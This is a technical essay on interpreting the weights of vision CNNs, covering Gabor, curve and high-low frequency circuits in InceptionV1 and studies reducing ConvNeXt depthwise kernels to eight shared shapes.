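Kernels beyond the first layer are applied to the previous layer's channels, so their weights are hard to interpret without knowing what those channels respond to. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, gives this as the reason people often look at the weights of the first layer but not at the others. In the Circuits project, Olah and others at OpenAI tried to interpret the later weights too, mostly in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google published in 2014. According to *Visualizing Weights*, there was no known earlier work that mapped weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

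*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies curves because a curve detector seemed a modest step from an edge-detecting Gabor filter, which most researchers already accepted. If later units are short, comprehensible combinations of Gabor units, the fixed Gabor functions help explain layers beyond the first, though the explanation depends as much on the rules for combining the functions as on the functions themselves.

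### Families of units in the first five layers

Here, a unit, or neuron, is one output channel of a layer, with negative values set to zero. The Circuits researchers sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families based on the images that excite them, synthetic images optimised to excite them, and their connections to the layers before and after.

| Layer | Units | Kernel sizes | Some of the families |
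|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7×7 | Gabor filters (44%), colour contrast (about 41%) |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1×1 | complex Gabor units, colour contrast, low frequencies |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3×3 | lines (about 25%), tiny curves, corners, textures, colours |
| mixed3a | 256 | 1×1 to 5×5 | high–low frequency detectors (6%), early curves, small circles, triangles |
| mixed3b | 480 | 1×1 to 5×5 | curves (2%), object boundaries, parting fur, eyes and small heads |

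The shares for Gabor filters, high–low frequency detectors and curves correspond to 28, 15 and 10 units. *Distill*, an item in the Dynamically Typed newsletter, reports that Gabor filters and colour-contrast units together make up 85% of the first layer.

People defined these families, and the researchers regard many of them as categories of convenience. The label "Gabor" is thus a judgement by eye and is less informative than the residual of a fit would be. Olah estimated that the group understood about 80% of early vision and about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons.

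The Gabor filters and colour-contrast units in InceptionV1's first layer are less clean than those in other networks. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) instead show the first layer of a retrained version. They attribute its cleaner weights to batch normalisation, a later technique that rescales activations during training. How Gabor-like the filters look therefore depends partly on how well training worked.

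### Adding rectified Gabor units

Take an image of stripes that match a Gabor filter in orientation and frequency, and slide the stripes sideways. This changes their phase $\varphi$ relative to the filter, and the filter's output is close to $\cos\varphi$ times a constant. The unit passes on only the positive part, written $[t]_+=\max(0,t)$, so it is silent for half of all phases. Adding a unit with the opposite weights fills in the missing half:

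$$[\cos\varphi]_+ + [-\cos\varphi]_+ = |\cos\varphi|$$

The sum no longer depends on which side of an edge is dark, but it still falls to zero at 90 and 270 degrees. Two more units, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, remove those gaps:

$$[\cos\varphi]_+ + [-\cos\varphi]_+ + [\sin\varphi]_+ + [-\sin\varphi]_+ = |\cos\varphi|+|\sin\varphi|$$

This sum varies only between 1 and 1.41. With eight evenly spaced phases, the largest response is 8% above the smallest. The small variation depends on rectifying the outputs before adding them, because otherwise the outputs of opposite filters cancel exactly.

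The second layer of InceptionV1 is well suited to this. It is a 1×1 convolution, so each of its units computes a weighted sum of the first layer's rectified outputs at a single position. The complex Gabor units have positive weights on several Gabor units of similar orientation, including pairs whose own weights are opposite. The first layer's Gabor units usually come in such pairs. Max pooling between the two layers keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which adds some tolerance to shifts.

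The name comes from complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to an edge or grating of the right orientation largely regardless of its phase. Cadena (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations of early layers of CNNs*, describes two classic models of these cells. Hubel and Wiesel's model adds the responses of simple cells, much as above. The energy model squares the outputs of a cosine-phase and a sine-phase filter and adds them, which makes the response exactly constant across phase because $\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi=1$. The modulus in scattering networks is the square root of the same sum.

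No linear filter can reproduce the responses of a complex Gabor unit. If we measure brightness relative to mid-grey, $-x$ is the photographic negative of the image $x$. For any weights $w$, the linear response to the negative is $w\cdot(-x)=-(w\cdot x)$, while a complex Gabor unit responds about equally to $x$ and $-x$. A larger basis doesn't help, because the linear response changes sign for every set of weights. Gabor functions can still explain the unit if the explanation includes rectifying and summing the filter outputs.

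### From lines to curves

The third layer, conv2d2, has 3×3 kernels, so its units can combine complex Gabor units at neighbouring positions. Some respond to one longer line rather than to a patch of stripes, and others to tiny curves made of short oriented segments. These units also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their pattern. For example, a tiny curve detector responds somewhat to a straight edge along its tangent.

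The best-studied curve detectors are ten units in mixed3b. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that these units respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. A 7×7 first-layer kernel is too small to distinguish such a curve from a straight line. A circle of radius $R$ departs from its tangent by about $L^2/2R$ at a distance $L$ from the point of contact. For $R=60$, the departure is 0.075 pixels at three pixels from the kernel's centre. At 30 pixels it is 7.5 pixels, which a unit with a large enough receptive field can detect.

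One could imagine a very wide linear filter in the shape of a curve. Gaussian derivatives can describe one, but not at low order. Take the horizontal bar detector $g_{yy}$ and bend it into a parabola with curvature $\kappa=1/R$. For a slight bend,

$$g_{yy}\!\left(x,\;y-\tfrac{\kappa x^2}{2}\right)\approx g_{yy}-\frac{\kappa}{2}\,x^2 g_{yyy} = g_{yy}-\frac{\kappa}{2}\left(\sigma^2 g_{yyy}+\sigma^4 g_{xxyyy}\right)$$

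A 2-jet at that scale omits the terms that distinguish a curve from a line, which are of orders three and five. A basis extended to order five would include them, but the resulting filter's response would still change sign on a photographic negative, whereas Cammarata and colleagues found that the learned detectors are largely insensitive to brightness, colour and texture.

The network builds its curve detectors mainly from earlier curve and line detectors. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues examine the 5×5 array of weights that connects an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation. The positive weights form a curve of that orientation, so a response from the early detector at any point along the curve increases the later detector's response. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same tangent, so a curve that bends the other way suppresses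 the later detector's response.

### Rotated copies of one weight pattern

Most of these weights repeat. Olah and colleagues selected four early and four late curve detectors, each set spaced 90 degrees apart, and laid out the sixteen arrays that connect them. Turning both detectors by the same angle turns the array between them as well. Writing $T$ for this rotation, they express the symmetry as

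$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

with the spatial pattern rotated accordingly. If the symmetry were exact, four arrays, one for each angle between the early and the late detector, would determine all sixteen. A fixed basis compresses weights by prescribing their shape. Here the shape can be anything, and the saving comes from reusing it.

The symmetry is approximate, and Olah and colleagues chose these four detectors because their weights were clean and their spacing even. Other families lack a rotated copy, but the pattern recurs widely enough to make coincidence unlikely. Line detectors receive positive weights from colour-contrast units of all hues when the colour changes across the line, and negative weights when it changes along the line. Circle detectors of increasing size appear in successive layers, each assembled from curve detectors in roughly the same arrangement. The network therefore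 has scaled copies of one pattern, like a wavelet family, but it builds the larger copies in deeper layers instead of sampling a wider function in the same layer.

Olah and colleagues also trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1, forcing half of its units to come in sixteen rotated copies. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, it learned curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parting fur, as InceptionV1 does. This suggests that a network can learn these features under exact rotational symmetry. The network's accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it, so the experiment does not show how the constraint affects accuracy.

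### Tests with natural and drawn curves

A unit whose weights form a curve might still respond mostly to something else. Cammarata and colleagues therefore tested the ten detectors in several ways, studying unit 379 of mixed3b in the most detail. This unit gives a positive output in 11% of cases across ImageNet, and strong outputs are rare.

For this unit Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the unit responded to each. He used four labels: a curve of the unit's orientation, an imperfect curve, a curve more than 45 degrees off, and no curve. The strongest responses came from curves of the unit's orientation, and the weakest positive ones came largely from images with imperfect curves or no curve. Because weak responses are far more common than strong ones, Cammarata and colleagues weighted the images by how much they contribute to the unit's average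 output. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of that output.

They attribute the rest to labelling errors and to images that excite the unit by accident, and support this by visualising which units in the previous layer drove the response. These pictures often show faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They are a somewhat circular check on his labels, since the previous layer contains curve detectors and a response that passed through them will look like a curve whatever the photograph shows. The 55% is the more cautious figure, though it comes from one unit and one person's labels.

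Drawn images allow a cleaner test because the experimenter can set the orientation and radius exactly. Simple drawings of arcs produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the detectors' average on ImageNet images. The strongest responses came from arcs with the orientation and curvature that the optimised images had suggested, and the detectors still responded when the colours changed or the shapes were filled in. Angles produced a weaker response when one arm lined up with the tangent of the unit's curve, and the strongest response when both arms together came closest to the curve. Gradually rounding the corner increased the response further. This is consistent with a detector built from straight pieces along a curve.

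To compare the ten units, Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that excite one of them. As that unit's response faded, its neighbour's rose, and each unit's response was roughly Gaussian around its own orientation. Together the ten units cover most of the circle, but unevenly, with two large gaps on one side and smaller ones on the other. Units that respond to curves of two orientations partly fill these gaps.

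Two findings do not fit an idealised curve detector well. First, tiny changes in the orientation or curvature of a drawn arc could shift the response by several standard deviations. A smooth function of angle would not change so sharply, and the Gabor units of conv2d1 show the same sensitivity. Second, the detectors also respond to short lines that stick out at right angles from the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues list several possible reasons, including the spokes of wheels and a side effect of how the network builds line detectors, but favour none of them.

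### A curve circuit with hand-set weights

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a new network to test whether their description of the circuit was complete enough to work. They set its weights from their understanding of the original network, without copying the learned weights. In the new network, Gabor filters feed simple line-like units, which feed lines and early curves, which in turn feed the final curve detectors. At each step the weights are positive along the tangent of the shape to be built, and each family of units consists of rotated copies.

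The hand-set circuit covers hundreds of units in five layers and has about 50,000 weights. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights, so they did not have to be chosen one by one. The artificial detectors responded approximately as the learned ones did to drawn arcs with a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust than the learned ones to changes in colour and texture.

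The artificial circuit is the best evidence that oriented filters can help explain features beyond the first layer. It serves a similar purpose to frozen-kernel training, but none of its weights were learned, so training could not have compensated for poor kernels. It shows that Gabor filters, rectification and a few rules for arranging weights are enough to detect drawn curves. However, matching the learned detectors' responses to drawn arcs is easier than passing a substitution test, which would put the artificial units into InceptionV1 and measure accuracy on photographs. The artificial units handle colour and texture poorly, which suggests that accuracy would fall. *Zoom In* also mentions many smaller weights on the learned detectors whose role is unclear, and some of these may well supply the missing robustness.

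The result does not single out the Gabor function either, since a circuit that began with first Gaussian derivatives might have done as well.

### Reading weights across several layers

Many units in mixed3a and mixed3b receive their input through two convolutions in a row, a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels and then a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution. The arrays described above combine the two. If $p_{ji}$ is the weight from input channel $i$ to intermediate channel $j$, and $w_{kj}$ is the kernel from there to unit $k$, the combined kernel is

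$$W_{ki}(a,b)=\sum_j w_{kj}(a,b)\,p_{ji}$$

For two larger convolutions, we convolve the kernels instead of multiplying them, $W_{ki}=\sum_j w_{kj}*p_{ji}$, and we can repeat this through any number of layers. The calculation would be exact if the layers were linear, but the network rectifies the intermediate channels. Schubert and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, warn that leaving out the rectification is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior". They use the approximation to see what influence an intermediate unit would have had if it had responded.

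The approximation can fail badly for a complex Gabor unit. If one intermediate channel computes $[c\cdot x]_+$, another computes $[-c\cdot x]_+$, where $c$ is a Gabor function, and the next unit adds them, the true output is $|c\cdot x|$. But the combined kernel is $c-c=0$, as if the unit ignored the image. Schubert and colleagues treat positive and negative influences separately, which would prevent the cancellation. In this example, however, the positive influences sum to $|c|$ at every pixel and the negative ones to $-|c|$, so the sums would show where the unit is sensitive but lose the stripes.

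Michelini and colleagues (2019), in work for the computer vision conference ICCV, take a different route and freeze the network's activation pattern for one image. At a given image $x_0$ every rectifier either passes its input on or blocks it, so one can replace it by a multiplication by 1 or 0. With these switches held fixed, everything between the pixels and a chosen unit becomes a single linear filter plus a constant:

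$$y(x_0)=A(x_0)\,x_0+b(x_0)$$

This is exact for $x_0$ and for any nearby image that leaves all switches unchanged. The rows of $A(x_0)$ are effective filters. Like first-layer filters, we can display them as pictures and compare them with Gabor functions or Gaussian derivatives.

The effective filter, however, depends on the image. For the unit above, it is $c$ when $c\cdot x_0$ is positive and $-c$ when it is negative. If the unit also adds the quarter-cycle pair, it has four effective filters, all Gabor functions of the same orientation and frequency, with phases of 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. A Gabor function would fit each one perfectly, but the phase tolerance that the second layer adds comes from switching between them. A good fit to effective filters therefore supports the basis as an account of what the network computes on one image, while the rule that selects the filter needs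 a separate explanation.

### High–low frequency detectors

Curve detectors were easy to predict from edge detectors, but nobody in the Circuits project had expected the fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or blurred texture on the other. In photographs, this contrast in texture often occurs where a sharp foreground object meets an out-of-focus background. Schubert and colleagues drew patterns with a different frequency on each side of a dividing line and rotated them. Each unit responded within a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

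A single Gabor function or Gaussian derivative of the image can't do this. Suppose the fine texture is a grating whose phase varies from photograph to photograph. Any linear filter's response to the grating is a constant times the cosine of the phase, which averages to zero across photographs. After rectification, the average is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, times the amplitude, so a rectified unit can measure how much fine texture is present. A later layer can then compare that amount in two places.

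Schubert and colleagues found that the network does something close to this. They factorised the weights $W_{ki}$ from conv2d2 to the detectors as

$$W_{ki}(a,b)\approx\sum_{r=1}^{2}S_{kr}(a,b)\,h_{ri},\qquad h_{ri}\ge 0$$

where $h_r$ is a non-negative mixture of input channels and $S_{kr}$ is the spatial pattern in which unit $k$ uses it. One mixture turned out to respond to high frequencies and the other to low ones, both mostly regardless of orientation. Their spatial patterns were nearly mirror images in sign, positive where the other was negative. Writing $H$ and $L$ for the maps that the two mixtures produce, a detector with orientation $\theta$ is thus approximately

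$$y_\theta=\big[D_\theta\star(L-H)+\beta\big]_+$$

where $\star$ means sliding the kernel over the map, $\beta$ is a constant, and $D_\theta$ has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other.

Schubert and colleagues remark in passing that the weights of that last kernel resemble those of the Sobel filter, a discrete first derivative. If $D_\theta$ were exactly a first Gaussian derivative, two fixed kernels would be enough to compute all fifteen orientations by steering. No linear basis on the image can reproduce the unit as a whole, but the step from texture maps to detector may be ordinary edge detection on those maps. This would be easy to test by measuring how much of the learned kernels' energy the two first derivatives capture. For a random 3×3 kernel the average is 2/9, or 22%, so a share near 100% would be informative.

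The two clusters of channels appear clearly in InceptionV1, perhaps partly because its 1×1 bottleneck already forces the weights into a similar form. But Schubert and colleagues recovered a high-frequency and a low-frequency mixture in other networks without this bottleneck. They found high–low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always at about 30% of the network's depth, and candidates in an AlexNet trained on photographs of places. Unit 181 of conv2d2 didn't fit the scheme well. It responds to a contrast between textures, so it has a spatial structure of its own, but its weights to one of the detectors were like those of a channel that simply measures fine texture.

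### Boundary detectors and units with unrelated triggers

In mixed3b, high–low frequency detectors feed mainly into boundary detectors. Schubert and colleagues ranked the units of that layer by the total strength of their weights from the fifteen detectors, and eight of the top twenty helped detect boundaries. Unit 345, for instance, responds to vertical boundaries. It receives positive weights along a vertical line from edge detectors, colour-contrast units, line-end detectors, and high–low frequency detectors. Its response depends little on which side has the fine texture, just as a complex Gabor unit's response does not depend on which side is dark.

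A Gaussian derivative may describe the edge that contributes to such a unit, but the unit combines several kinds of evidence that an object ends at this place. One boundary may have a strong brightness edge and no change of texture, and another the reverse. No template over pixels covers both. Olah and colleagues don't need one, since they treat the unit as a rectified sum over different maps, with the positive weights arranged in a line. A fixed spatial basis could supply that arrangement, but not the choice of maps to combine.

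Other units are hard to describe because they respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* gives the example of unit 55 in the deeper layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to activate it show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies, rather than a feature that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. These units make weights much harder to interpret, because if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

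They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network with more features than units spreads each feature over several units. Each feature is then a direction in activation space (a weighted sum of units) and need not correspond to any single unit.

### Sparse autoencoders and the gaps between curve detectors

Gorton (2024) looked for such directions in the first five layers of InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce the activations of a larger one from a few active features. Let $a$ be the vector of activations at one position. The autoencoder computes

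$$f=[W_e a+b_e]_+,\qquad \hat a=W_d f+b_d$$

and training minimises $\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$. This is close to the objective with which Olshausen and Field obtained Gabor-like functions from photographs, with activations in place of pixels and an added layer that computes the coefficients directly. Gorton gave the autoencoders twice as many features as inputs in the first layer, four times as many in the next two, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b.

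The autoencoders found additional curve detectors at orientations where the ten known units leave gaps. Gorton also reports that at least some units that had seemed uninterpretable contribute to interpretable features. So some of the curves that seemed to be missing from InceptionV1 were present, spread across units that nobody had counted as curve detectors.

The number of such features calls for some caution, because orientation is continuous and an autoencoder with many features to spare might divide it more finely than the network's later layers do. Features that fill a gap are more informative than features that fall between closely spaced detectors, because the view that single units are the right thing to count specifically predicted the gap.

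A feature spread over several units is a much smaller problem for a fixed basis than a complex Gabor unit or a high–low frequency detector. Suppose a unit serves two features, and its kernel on some channel is a mixture $w=\alpha u+\beta v$ of the kernels each feature would need alone. If $u$ and $v$ are weighted sums of the basis functions, so is $w$, and the basis still explains 100% of its energy. Polysemantic units are therefore not evidence against explaining kernels as weighted sums of a fixed basis.

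They do matter when each kernel has to match a single function. A unit that responds to both vertical and horizontal bars on the same channel might have the kernel $g_{xx}+g_{yy}$, which anyone sorting kernels by shape would call a blob detector. Both descriptions fit the same kernel, so choosing between them requires knowing whether later layers use the unit for bars or for blobs.

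## ConvNeXt: thousands of depthwise kernels reduced to eight

ConvNeXt, a family of image classifiers from 2022, is easier to examine beyond the first layer than InceptionV1. Its 7×7 depthwise kernels do not mix channels, so we can compare the kernels of the last block with fixed functions as easily as those of the first. Zahra Babaiee, Peyman Kiasari, Daniela Rus and Radu Grosu made these comparisons in a series of papers, which led them to claim that eight shapes can replace all the depthwise kernels of such a network.

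### Structure in the covariance of the kernels

For years, designers preferred stacks of small kernels, which leave little room for structure. When large depthwise kernels became common, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, looked at how the weights within a kernel vary together. They treated the $H$ kernels of layer $i$ as a sample of vectors with $k^2$ entries and computed their covariance matrix:

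$$\Sigma_i=\operatorname{Cov}\big[\operatorname{vec}(F_{i1}),\dots,\operatorname{vec}(F_{iH})\big]$$

This matrix would be diagonal if the weights were independent. In trained ConvNeXts and ConvMixers (a simpler depthwise design), neighbouring weights were correlated. The variance was largest at the centre of the kernel and spread outwards in deeper layers.

Trockman and colleagues then drew random kernels from a Gaussian distribution with this covariance and used them as starting values for new networks. On CIFAR-10, this nearly always beat the usual independent starting values, even when the covariance came from a network of a different width or depth. For a 256-channel ConvMixer, covariances from a 32-channel ConvMixer worked better than those from another 256-channel network. They also found a formula, built from Gaussians, that gives a suitable covariance without a trained network. In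 some cases, networks with frozen kernels drawn using this formula did better than networks whose kernels were trained from the usual starting values.

A covariance matrix cannot show whether kernels fall into distinct types. For example, a layer in which half the kernels are $\pm g_x$ and half are $\pm g_y$, with random signs, has the same covariance as a layer of edge detectors at every orientation, $\cos\varphi\,g_x+\sin\varphi\,g_y$. The frozen-kernel results suggest that smooth, centred kernels are often good enough for training, whether or not they belong to a small set of shapes.

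### Sorting a million kernels by shape

Babaiee and her co-authors looked directly for distinct types of depthwise kernels. Their first study, *Neural Echos* (2024), compared the kernels with receptive fields in the mammalian retina. The two most common types were on-centre kernels, with a positive centre and a negative surround, and off-centre kernels, with the signs reversed.

In a larger study, Babaiee and colleagues collected more than a million 7×7 kernels, and as many 5×5 ones, from networks trained on ImageNet. They subtracted each kernel's mean and scaled the result to unit length, leaving only the kernel's shape. Then they trained an autoencoder to compress each shape into a single number between 0 and 1 and to reconstruct the shape from that number. They fed the decoder evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1 to produce a continuous series of shapes, inspected 500 of them, and labelled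 stretches of the series by hand.

To classify a kernel, they compared it with 10,000 shapes from the series and took the closest. If $\tilde w$ is the centred kernel and $s$ the shape, the measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$c=\frac{\tilde w\cdot s}{\|\tilde w\|\,\|s\|}$$

A 7×7 kernel counted as classified if $1-c$ was below 0.3. For 5×5 kernels the limit was 0.2.

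| Network | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Kernels classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 28 million | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 28 million | 82.1% | 95.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 198 million | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 660 million | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| HorNet Tiny | 22 million | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| MogaNet Small | 25 million | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| ConvMixer 768/32 | 21 million | 80.1% | 56.6% |

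Babaiee and colleagues summarise the share of classified kernels as over 95% for ConvNeXt V2 and over 90% for ConvNeXt, but it is below 95% for the larger V2 networks in the table. Pretraining on a larger ImageNet with about 22,000 categories raises the share for V2 Huge to 92.4%. The researchers also suggest that more accurate networks have kernels that are easier to classify, but the trend within a family is often the reverse. The share falls from 81% for the smallest HorNet to 69% for the largest, and it is 55% for the largest MogaNet.

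The threshold is fairly loose. The closest shape accounts for $c^2$ of the centred kernel's energy, so a kernel with $c=0.7$ counts as classified even though the shape explains only 49% of that energy. Chance is still a poor explanation for the high shares, because a random direction in the 48-dimensional space of centred kernels has a cosine above 0.7 with a given shape only about once in 90 million cases. Even with 10,000 shapes, at most about one random kernel in 9,000 would pass. Smooth random kernels, such as those of Trockman and colleagues, would pass more often and make a stricter baseline.

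### Centres, crosses and edges

On-centre and off-centre kernels were the most common types in ConvNeXt V2, and Babaiee and colleagues describe both as differences of Gaussians. Cross-shaped versions of the two were the next most common, followed by first derivatives along $x$ and $y$, and then second derivatives. The weights of the first-derivative kernels summed to about zero, as they should for an edge detector.

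The proportions change with depth. Round centres and first derivatives become less common in later layers, while crosses become more common and make up almost all of the common patterns in the last layer. Crosses are the weakest point of the comparison with classical functions, since Babaiee and colleagues know of no exact formula for them. They propose the sum of two ridges,

$$e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}+e^{-y^2/2\sigma^2}$$

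but the learned crosses have a stronger centre than this.

Low-order Gaussian derivatives cannot fully describe a cross either. A cross looks the same after a quarter turn but different after an eighth of a turn, so in polar coordinates it contains a term in $\cos 4\theta$. A Gaussian derivative of order $N$ contains angular frequencies only up to $N$, so the 2-jet can reproduce the round part of a cross but not its arms. However, part of the cross shape may come from the pixel grid. A narrow round function sampled on whole pixels has one large value and four smaller ones beside it, which already looks like a plus sign.

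The line between round centres and crosses is also somewhat arbitrary. The 18 versions of ConvNeXt V2 split into two groups with quite different proportions of round centres and crosses. When Babaiee and colleagues merged the two labels, this difference disappeared, and on-centre and off-centre kernels were about equally common in every version.

### The kernels that did not fit

Many of ConvMixer's unclassified kernels look like noisy versions of the familiar shapes. To test this, Babaiee and colleagues trained a ConvMixer once for 50 epochs (passes through the training images), starting from differences of Gaussians and their derivatives instead of random values. The share of classified kernels rose from 57% to 96%, and accuracy from 66.4% to 69.0%. The kernels appear to have changed little during training, so the 96% mostly reflects the starting values, but the gain in accuracy suggests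 that those values were useful.

Other exceptions don't look like noise. In HorNet Tiny, hardly any kernels in layer 14 fit the series, while the layers on either side look normal, and Babaiee and colleagues could not find the cause. Networks with 5×5 kernels, such as EfficientNet, develop solid squares in one corner of the grid, mostly in one or two layers. Two EfficientNets trained from different random starting values developed them in similar places, so the architecture is probably part of the cause.

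The familiar kernel shapes also seem to need a large and varied collection of training photographs. A ConvMixer trained on only ten ImageNet categories until it overfitted had kernels without clear patterns, and so did one trained on CIFAR-10, so the depthwise design alone does not guarantee these shapes.

### Copying frozen kernels between networks

*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, by Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, extends the group's claim about shapes by proposing that some sets of kernels suit visual data in general, and that depthwise networks tend towards them regardless of dataset, task or architecture. This conflicts with the usual reading of Yosinski and colleagues' transfer experiments, in which later layers transferred less well than early ones.

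Babaiee and colleagues repeated one of those experiments with ConvNeXt Tiny. They trained a network on ImageNet's man-made objects, copied its depthwise kernels into a new network, froze them, and trained everything else on the natural objects.

| Depthwise kernels in the network for natural objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on natural objects | 86.9% |
| All 18 layers copied from the network for man-made objects | 86.9% |
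| The same kernels, shuffled across layers | 86.2% |
| Only the first three layers' kernels, repeated throughout | 86.9% |

Kernels from the deepest layers thus transferred without loss, and the layer a kernel came from hardly mattered. This could mean either that the kernels are general or that the network works well with almost any reasonable kernels, as long as its other weights can be trained around them. Telling these explanations apart would require adding a network with random frozen kernels to the same table.

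The comparison with 2014 is also uneven, because Yosinski and colleagues copied standard layers, which contain the channel mixing as well as the spatial patterns. When Babaiee and colleagues copied all 49 layers of ResNet-50, which also has standard layers, the network kept 92.5% of its accuracy. Smaller ResNets kept less, some of them hardly more than the 2014 network. Shortcut connections alone can't explain why ResNet-50 transfers well, since the small ResNets have them too. Babaiee and colleagues add that the deepest and most accurate networks show the least specialisation, although they should show the most if later layers specialised by nature.

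They also ran the experiment in reverse on ResNet-18, freezing the last layers and training the early ones. By the 2014 reasoning, the result would mean that the late layers are general and the early ones specialised. The loss in such experiments seems to depend on how much of the network is frozen and from which end, so it is an uncertain measure of specialisation.

The next experiments used ConvNeXt Femto, a small version of ConvNeXt, on six image collections: food photographs, sketches, CIFAR-10, STL-10 (a small set of everyday objects), pets and flowers. Networks with copied kernels have an advantage because part of each network is already trained. To make the comparison fair, Babaiee and colleagues also copied each trained network's kernels into a new network for the same collection. On pets, ordinary training gave 36.3% accuracy and this control gave 52.4%. Kernels from the food network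 gave 61.9%, although food and pets look very different.

Kernels learned from larger datasets generally did better than those from smaller ones, with exceptions. On pets, kernels from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs gave 56.0% accuracy, less than the 63.9% from kernels learned from 50,000 sketches. Using the pet network's kernels for food lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, so depthwise kernels learned from about 4,000 pictures are evidently worse than those learned from 75,000. This result and the patternless kernels from CIFAR-10 are hard to reconcile with the words "regardless of dataset". The evidence better supports a narrower hypothesis, that networks trained on enough varied images learn interchangeable kernels.

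Kernels are also interchangeable across architectures. When Babaiee and colleagues moved ImageNet-trained kernels from HorNet Tiny into ConvNeXt Femto, accuracy on pets was 60.3%, compared with 56.0% for Femto's own ImageNet kernels. Kernels from the larger ConvNeXt Tiny gave 67.0%.

### From fifty candidates to eight

In the third step, the group asked how many different shapes a network needs. It first reported the answer in *We Need Far Fewer Unique Filters than We Thought* (2024), and *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025) describes the search in full.

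They again trained an autoencoder with a one-dimensional code on centred 7×7 kernels of unit length, and took 50, 25 or 10 evenly spaced shapes from it as candidates. For each kernel $w$ of a trained network and each candidate $f$, they looked for the scale $a$ and offset $b$ that minimise $\|w-(af+b)\|^2$. If $f$ has zero mean and unit length, the solution is simple:

$$a=f\cdot w,\qquad b=\bar w$$

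where $\bar w$ is the mean of the kernel's weights. They replaced the kernel with the closest of these approximations and measured accuracy without retraining. The offset ensures that the replacement has the same sum of weights as the original, so the response to a uniform patch stays exactly the same.

Evenly spaced candidates are a crude choice, so Babaiee and colleagues also searched for a better set in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. They tried removing each of the 50 candidates in turn, discarded the one whose removal reduced accuracy least, and repeated this with the rest. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left. They then sampled four new shapes around each of the best ten and ran the search again, which left eight. A separate search in the smaller ConvNeXt V2 Pico gave a similar set.

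| Kernels after substitution | V2 Pico | V2 Tiny | V2 Huge | HorNet Tiny | HorNet Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.3% | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% | 83.5% |
| 50 evenly spaced candidates | 75.0% | 75.4% | 84.0% | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| 25 evenly spaced candidates | 72.0% | 66.9% | 80.4% | 78.3% | 80.9% |
| 10 evenly spaced candidates | 23.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% | 70.5% |
| 8 from the search | 73.1% | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% | 78.1% |
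| 8 random kernels | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With the eight kernels, Tiny loses 6.3 points, while Huge, which has 49,632 depthwise kernels, loses only 3.5. The search did not use Huge or HorNet, so these results are strong evidence that the eight shapes are not specific to one network.

The figure for Tiny may be slightly too favorable, because Tiny's accuracy guided the search. Tiny is also the only network in the table that does better with the eight filters than with the 50, although 50 candidates should usually allow a closer fit.

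The collapse with ten evenly spaced candidates shows that the choice of shapes matters a lot. Even spacing can skip a short stretch of the series that many kernels need, and the closest candidate may be a quite different pattern. This affects HorNet much less than ConvNeXt, and it is unclear why.

Eight random kernels are a much easier control to beat. On average, even the best of the eight explains less than a tenth of a centred kernel's energy. The substitution therefore removes nearly everything except each kernel's mean, so the drop in accuracy to about chance is unsurprising. Eight other smooth shapes would be a harder control to beat.

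### What the eight kernels compute

Babaiee and colleagues call kernels 1 to 4 difference operators, kernels 5 and 6 first Gaussian derivatives, kernel 7 a difference of Gaussians and kernel 8 a narrow Gaussian. They also print all 392 weights.

One large weight dominates six of the eight kernels. Each kernel has approximately unit length, so the square of a weight is its share of the energy, and the largest weight in these six holds between 72% and 96%. In kernels 1 to 4, this weight is one pixel below, to the right of, above or to the left of the centre, with smaller negative weights at the centre and beyond. These kernels mostly shift the channel by one pixel and subtract some of the original.

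Kernel 7 has a centre weight of 0.98, and no other weight exceeds 0.07 in magnitude. An identity kernel plus a constant reproduces over 98% of kernel 7's energy. Up to the fitted scale and offset, kernel 7 therefore combines each pixel with the average over the surrounding 7×7 window. This gives a centre-surround detector with a very flat surround when the weights sum to zero, while the layer passes the channel on almost unchanged when the offset cancels the surround.

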